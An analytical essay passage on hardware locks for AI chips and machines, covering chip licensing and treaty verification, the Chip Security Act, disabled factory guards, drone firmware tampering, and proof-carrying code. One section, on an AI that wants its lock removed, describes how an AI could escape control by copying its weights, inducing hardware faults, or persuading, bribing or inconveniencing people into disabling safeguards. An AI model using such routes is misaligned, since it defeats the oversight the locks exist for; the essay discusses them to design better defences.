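No chip contains these blocks yet, and adding them would take years and need the help of a leading chip designer. The design controls only whether a chip runs, and a version that permits some AI models but not others is an idea for future work.

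### Using what is already on the chip

The quickest approach is to use parts that AI chips already have. The H100 has counters that record its calculations, memory use, power and communication with other chips. New firmware could compare these counts with the limits in a licence. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to turn on features already built into their processors.

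Firmware could also perform some of FlexHEG's functions. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for internal tasks, and at least one of them can access everything on the chip. Secure boot prevents the owner from replacing these processors' firmware. It also means a government would need the manufacturer's help to add the lock, but the government wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

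Ansari considers these counters the weakest of the three designs against a hostile owner. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker can get altered firmware past secure boot by inducing an error, as happened with Tesla's computer. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

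These chips have security features, but Nvidia designed them for cloud companies whose customers share hardware. Ansari would therefore use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate and the government can punish any that don't. Sealed enclosures would come later, for agreements between states.

### Resisting a state or catching it

People who propose these locks disagree about how secure they have to be. Supporters of FlexHEG want protection that holds against governments, since a treaty restrains governments. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that protection has to start in the hardware because there are many cheap ways to tamper with checks that don't. Mathematical proofs about a computation could in theory replace some of the hardware, but producing them still takes far too much computing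 power for AI.

Ansari would accept a lock that a state can break, as long as the tampering leaves evidence. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from misusing nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it. Companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting rule are easier to guard against, because they will mostly look for software weaknesses, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-funded groups outside government might also attack some chips physically.

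Large violations are much easier to catch than small ones. Suppose that a country has 100,000 chips and has tampered with 5% of them, and that inspectors examine 100 chips at random. The chance that at least one of those chips is altered is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Even if the inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they have about a 92% chance of finding one. If the country has altered only 100 chips, the chance that the sample includes one is under 10%, but 100 chips wouldn't be enough to train a leading model. The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from all the chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could report some altered chips as lost, although thousands of lost chips would look suspicious.

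Detection also has to be quick. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when rival states would keep an agreement to limit AI development. They find the agreement would be stable if early detection limits a cheating state's chance of winning the AI race to 75%, the participants think an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

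A rough calculation shows how these numbers fit together. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 and winning the race 1.5, and let losing and catastrophe both be worth 0. The expected value of cheating is then

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is almost the same as keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the cheating state's chance of winning to 50%, the value of cheating would fall to about 0.68. All these inputs are guesses, and a government that valued winning much more highly might cheat anyway.

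I think Ansari is right about a country that wants to cheat while appearing to comply. But evidence of tampering does little to deter a government that has openly left the treaty and expelled the inspectors. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction. They say an enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering is enough for checking what chips have done, but a promise about future use needs one that responds by disabling the chip. Evidence also doesn't help with smuggled chips, because inspectors can't examine a chip if they don't know where it is.

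The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Although Petrie and colleagues aim for enclosures that resist states, Petrie and Aarne write that the system only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They would also rely on spies, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A company that wanted to cheat would have to limit the plan to a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might report it. That risk doesn't always prevent cheating, since dozens of Volkswagen employees helped alter its cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed.

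RAND's report is more cautious than either position and calls for more research on whether these mechanisms can stay secure while an adversary has the chip. This seems to me the best description of the current evidence, because nobody has built a full version of any of the three designs and let skilled attackers try to break it, as happened with the IBM 4758. Estimates of what it would cost to break them are therefore mostly inferred from the designs.

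### Whether the buyer can trust the lock

A lock that stops a country from misusing its chips could also let a foreign government shut down that country's hospitals, banks and research. Officials in the buying country cannot easily check that the circuit does only what the seller says. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and that operators of a data centre with no outside connections might object to sending out data for each licence. The paper estimates this data at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would send 160 kilobytes.

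To address the worry about backdoors, FlexHEG's designers would make the whole design public, so that each country's experts can examine it and take finished chips apart. They would also keep the self-destruction circuit separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely. But public designs don't remove the problem. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design the system might add subtle weaknesses, for example by choosing an enclosure that a certain kind of laser can defeat. The state could then use these weaknesses to escape the rules itself or to sabotage other countries' chips.

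Requiring several governments to approve each restriction would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the lock. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect comparison because it works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their reactors.

The lock would also bind countries that have to import advanced chips more tightly than countries that can make their own. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make advanced chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unlocked ones. American companies could lose sales, since foreign buyers who don't trust a locked chip have a reason to find another supplier. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. If chip production spreads to more countries, fewer of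 the world's chips will have to carry the lock.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a bill with the less intrusive goal of finding chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

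The law defines this mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, statements from companies and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that one of these would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose which.

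Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, criticises the bill for describing inspections as "periodic" and not requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Moving them would also undermine the sampling calculation, which works only if the owner can't choose what the inspectors see. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and says an earlier version of the bill had shorter ones.

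The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could do this. According to Newsroom America, Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. His account is weak evidence, though it fits Ansari's view that software location checks need no fundamental research. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

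In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three measures on exports to China, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. China objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A similar attempt had failed the year before, when Nvidia, with White House support, led lobbying that removed a different export measure from that year's bill.

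This time the measures stayed in the final text of the defense bill, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China, and Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

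One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would instead require checks on where chips go after they're sold. Under the committee's version of that act, a chip that ended up in the wrong country would still work, and if the Commerce Department chose inspections, the chips wouldn't need new hardware.

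## Owners, captors and the machine itself

A hardware lock has to withstand factory workers who want to finish a job on time, as well as governments that smuggle AI chips. The workers are a less obvious threat, but they have the machine all day and permission to touch it. How long a lock lasts depends partly on what the person with access to it wants and whether anyone nearby objects.

### Disabled guards in German factories

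Many factory machines have an interlocked guard, a door or cover with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers, now part of DGUV, published a study of how often people in metalworking companies disable guards and similar devices. It used a questionnaire, which 940 people answered, about 65% of them inspectors or workplace safety specialists. They estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were disabled, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily for certain tasks (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*).

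The 37% figure is an average of opinions rather than a count of devices. The companies' safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. A DGUV press release also changed the claim to "at least 37%" of machines, which is a different quantity.

For the second part of the study, inspectors recorded 202 cases that they noticed on factory visits or that staff pointed out. This sample probably contains too many easily visible cases, but it shows that disabling a guard took little effort. It took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool or key. Accidents had happened on 27 of these machines and near misses on 13, though the disabled guard was not always the cause. On a scale from 1 to 6, the inspectors rated the danger at 4.2, while the operators rated it at 2.5.

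In the questionnaire, 43% of the reasons people gave were about saving time. If a disabled guard saves two minutes per shift, six shifts make up for the 12 minutes spent disabling it. Other workers wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. On roughly 30% to 40% of the machines whose guards people had disabled for automatic running or for setting up, workers couldn't do that work with the guard active. Employers tolerated the disabled guard in almost 60% of the 202 cases. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own technicians had shown the customer how to disable it.

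DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the results of a later survey, carried out between 2020 and 2022. Its 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a disabled safeguard, including 10% where it was permanent. For wood and metal companies the estimate was 39.6%. This doesn't show that metalworking got worse after 2006, because the earlier figure was a share of devices and the later one is a share of machines, which often have several devices. If a machine has three guards and each has a 15% chance of being out of action, the chance that at least one is out of action is

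1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

So the 57% of respondents who thought the practice had become less common over ten years could well be right.

Half the respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware that a safeguard had been disabled. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Some of this difference may arise because managers have more reason to ignore the practice when a machine is hard to use with its guard on. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks, cites an estimate that disabled safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

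### Treating the motive as a design fault

Manufacturers naturally respond by making the guard harder to disable. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocked guards, also requires the designer to reduce people's reasons for disabling it. An amendment to an early version, ISO (2007), notes that alternative modes of operation can avoid the "temptation and/or motivation of defeat". For example, a machine could have a setting-up mode in which it runs slowly with the door open while the worker holds down a button.

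The idea later became a whole clause, titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" in the contents list from DIN, the German standards institute. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that sells interlocks, describes a four-step process. The designer installs the interlock properly, considers whether workers would still have a reason to defeat it, removes that reason if possible, and only then adds obstacles. The current edition of the standard is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

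This puts much of the blame on the designer. A British study of computer-controlled machine tools, announced in *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), also pointed to poor machine design. Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* says that a machine counts as unsafe if people have a strong incentive to tamper with it, so nobody should operate it.

Suppose a circuit slows a household robot's arms whenever something warm comes within two metres. If the owner has a cat, the robot might take an hour to empty the dishwasher. The owner would have the same motive to disable the circuit as the factory workers, and no inspector or manager to stop them. Under ISO 14119, the manufacturer would have to treat that delay as a safety problem.

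Better sensing could remedy this by making the robot slow down only for people. In the later German survey, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, as an especially useful measure. Respondents also said that workers disable light barriers and similar devices less often than movable guards, apparently because these devices get in the way less. But such a camera depends on software, which someone could alter remotely. A simple circuit avoids that risk, but it also reacts to the cat, which gives the owner a reason to open the case. I think a manufacturer should usually accept some extra software and keep a cruder limit in hardware, set high enough that ordinary use rarely reaches it.

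### Flight limits on consumer drones

The Chinese company DJI programmed its consumer drones to stay below a maximum height and out of restricted areas such as airports. In 2017, owners found ways to remove both limits through the drone's software and shared them online. This isn't surprising, since the limits were software locks and the owners had the drones at home. Their motives were often similar to those of the factory workers, because a height limit can also stop someone from filming a mountain. In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking most such flights in the United States and began showing warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

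Armies alter the same drones on a much larger scale. Euromaidan Press' *UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time* reports that Russian forces were replacing the firmware on thousands of DJI drones a month, using updates from central servers. In February 2024 a Ukrainian hacker group said it had broken into those servers and caused a serious malfunction, but this only slowed the updates temporarily. People who replace a manufacturer's firmware still have to trust whoever supplies the new version. The owner of a household robot that can pick up a knife takes the same risk by downloading an "unlocked" version from a stranger.

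### What captors find in a drone

Captors often want to read what the machine contains and may have no interest in removing its lock. Read-only memory does not stop them from reading the contents.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone attacking a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, crashed into a wall and killed three people. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, explains that operators sent the drone towards the station and its onboard software then chose the exact target, probably a propane tank. The software ran on an NVIDIA Jetson computer and was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code that told it which objects to attack.

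An enemy that captures a drone steered by radio gets the airframe but not the human pilot's judgement. A drone that selects its own targets has to carry that ability on board. The more an army relies on such drones, the more it loses with each one that comes down intact. The captor may learn what the drone looks for and how to hide from it, and can perhaps copy the model into its own weapons.

The drones in these attacks also had no radio antennas. This protects them from jamming, but nobody can order a lost drone to erase itself, so any protection has to work on board. Secure boot wouldn't have hidden the code, because it controls what a computer runs, not who can read it. Encryption would help if the key disappeared in the crash. Operators could load the key just before launch into memory that goes blank without power. Someone who reached the wreck while the computer was still running might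 recover the key, and a brief loss of power in flight would leave the drone unable to restart its software. On a weapon that flies only once, however, a false alarm wastes one cheap drone, so self-erasure is far easier to justify than on a bank's security module or a care robot.

Both sides in the war seem to have tried harsher methods. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of an article in that magazine from April 2025, describes malware in Ukrainian drones that is meant to stop Russian troops from studying or reusing them, and perhaps to reveal the location of troops who try. The evidence is thin, consisting of a social media video and a Reddit post. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* reports that Russian forces have wired explosives to the satellite terminals on some of their drones. Such a trap is a form of tamper response, but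 it attacks the person as well as the data. It could as easily kill a civilian who finds the wreck, so it has no place in a commercial product.

Designers can also assume that the enemy will capture the machine, and keep valuable secrets off it. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Iran had recovered a Dive-LD, a six-metre underwater drone that malfunctioned while the US Navy was using it to survey waters near the Strait of Hormuz. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, the Navy described the vehicle as defective and unclassified. The Navy and the manufacturer, Anduril, had an interest in playing down the loss, but outside analysts also doubted that Iran would gain a decisive advantage. This approach is harder to apply to an AI-guided machine, because the model may be the most valuable secret on board and the machine can't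 work without it.

### An AI that wants its own lock removed

A physical lock can be far stronger against an AI than against a person. Suppose a language model runs on a server, and a switch on the circuit board disconnects the server from the internet. The model can produce any text and run any program on the server, but no text or program can move the switch. Time and spare copies of the hardware help an owner defeat a lock, but they don't help an attacker that can't touch it.

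The designer still has to make the lock fully physical. If a program can also operate the switch, the AI may find a way to run that program or exploit a flaw in it. Software can induce some hardware errors, so an AI might disturb the lock without touching it. It might also escape the lock by copying its weights to another server, so the lock on the network connection matters more than the lock on learning.

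A robot with good hands could open a panel in its own chest about as well as a technician could, and it could take all night if necessary. The manufacturer could fit an interlock, like those used in factories, that cuts power to the arms when the panel opens. This works against one robot alone, but in a warehouse with fifty robots, a second one could open the first. The designer would then need a lock that resists a patient attacker with tools, just as they would to keep out an owner.

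An AI without a body could ask a person to do the work, as the T-800 does when it talks the Connors through opening its head. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect advanced AI systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that a small group with too much power becomes a target. They already counted deceiving and manipulating people among the abilities of language models. AI systems have since become more capable and now often work as agents that can send messages and place orders, which makes it easier for them to enlist people. However, getting someone to do a small favour is much easier than getting a trained guard to open a lock.

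The AI may not need to be very persuasive. The German surveys show that people disable safety devices to save a few minutes, without any prompting from the machine. If an AI worked slowly or often stopped with an error while its lock was on, its owner would have the same motive, and might remove the lock believing it was their own idea. At the plant that the Triton malware attacked, someone had left the safety controllers' key in the wrong position before the attackers needed it.

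The people who can open the lock should not depend on the AI to get their work done. Requiring two people to open it, and sending their instructions through a channel the AI can't write to, would also make bribery and false work orders harder. These measures slow down repairs, and a family with a household robot is unlikely to adopt them.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to take such decisions away from individuals. They propose hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. They call this proof-carrying code, a term from the 1990s.

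Suppose, for example, that a robot's arm must never receive a speed command above 250 millimetres per second. The program takes a requested speed v and sends the smaller of v and 250. If v is at most 250, it sends v, and otherwise it sends 250. Both outputs obey the limit, and the two cases cover every possible request, including ones no tester would think of trying. The hardware checks this argument once and then runs the program.

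The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express most of mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of code. Finding a proof may mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, though dividing the work helps. A 40-step proof with two choices at each step has 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 steps, the total drops to 2^20 + 2^20, or about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write the program and the proof, while people would set the rules and write the checker. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a false proof would fail the check.

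They propose that one AI system study what another has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because they don't expect anyone to prove much about a large neural network directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy version of this. A network learned to add numbers, an automated system turned that skill into a short program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. It isn't clear that a short program could recognise a child behind a curtain, which is a far less tidy task than addition.

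The hardware also has to withstand tampering by people. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields, with precise rules for when the device should warn other devices and when it should erase its keys. Some devices could also destroy parts of themselves. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger these defences to disable the hardware. They want to prove that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, which goes well beyond what any certificate for a sealed module now covers. They also cite Intel's SGX as an example of secure hardware, but researchers have since extracted its keys with cheap equipment.

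Their main argument for doing this relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if a computer can't be proved safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is persuasive for a program running on an idealised computer, but whether it applies to a real machine depends on how well the mathematical description fits that machine.

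### Does the proof describe this machine?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that a formal model generally won't fit the physical world well enough. Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of a robot in a kitchen. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a proof-based tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but the proof didn't cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If perfect software eliminated that share, the chance of failure would still be about 40%.

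Dickson also argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require modeling its effects on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, he argues, nobody could measure a body or a brain precisely enough to supply the starting data. He doubts that AI will solve these problems before the dangers arrive.

His last objection matters most for hardware locks. Suppose a robot comes with a flawless proof that it can't exceed a certain speed. The buyer still has to check that the robot matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits, no defects and no hidden additions. A full check might require taking the robot apart, and it would have to be repeated because someone could alter the robot after each inspection. The access that inspectors need would also create new opportunities for attackers.

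The Xbox One supports Dickson's point, because induced errors defeated boot code that apparently had no bugs. A proof about that code would have relied on the processor carrying out each instruction as written. Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that their proofs would cover such disturbances too, but those proofs would need an accurate model of how a chip behaves under attack, and attackers keep finding effects that designers left out of their models.

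Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He accepted most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers can design new machines whose properties are easy to prove, so they don't have to prove things about arbitrary machines. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have good approximations for each field. Another commenter objected that these approximations are local and rest heavily on experiments, so they don't form one chain of proof from particles to a finished device.

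Omohundro also correctly forecast that AI would get much better at finding proofs. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This answers the doubt about whether anyone could produce enough proofs, but it doesn't help anyone describe the physical machine correctly or choose the right rules.

The dispute is narrower than it first appears. Omohundro says he mainly wants to secure the infrastructure around AI, including the chips it runs on. One of Dickson's critics notes that some proposals are modest, such as a DNA machine that can't make certain listed pathogens. It is realistic today to prove that a program never sends a robot a speed above 250, but not that it never harms anyone, because people would first have to define harm and then describe everything the robot might affect. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea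 of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

I think proof-checking is most promising for the small parts of a lock: the boot code, the signature check and the circuit that erases the keys. These are short enough to prove correct, and mistakes in them are often impossible to repair later. A proof would prevent attackers from exploiting such mistakes, but the manufacturer would still need physical protection against other attacks.

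Even perfect proof-checking chips would restrain only the AI systems that run on them. When a commenter said that an AI could build its own computers in a hidden place, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge" and said that the greatest danger would come before all AI systems run on one proven infrastructure. Until then, an AI that can copy itself, or a person who wants to help it, can use an ordinary computer instead.
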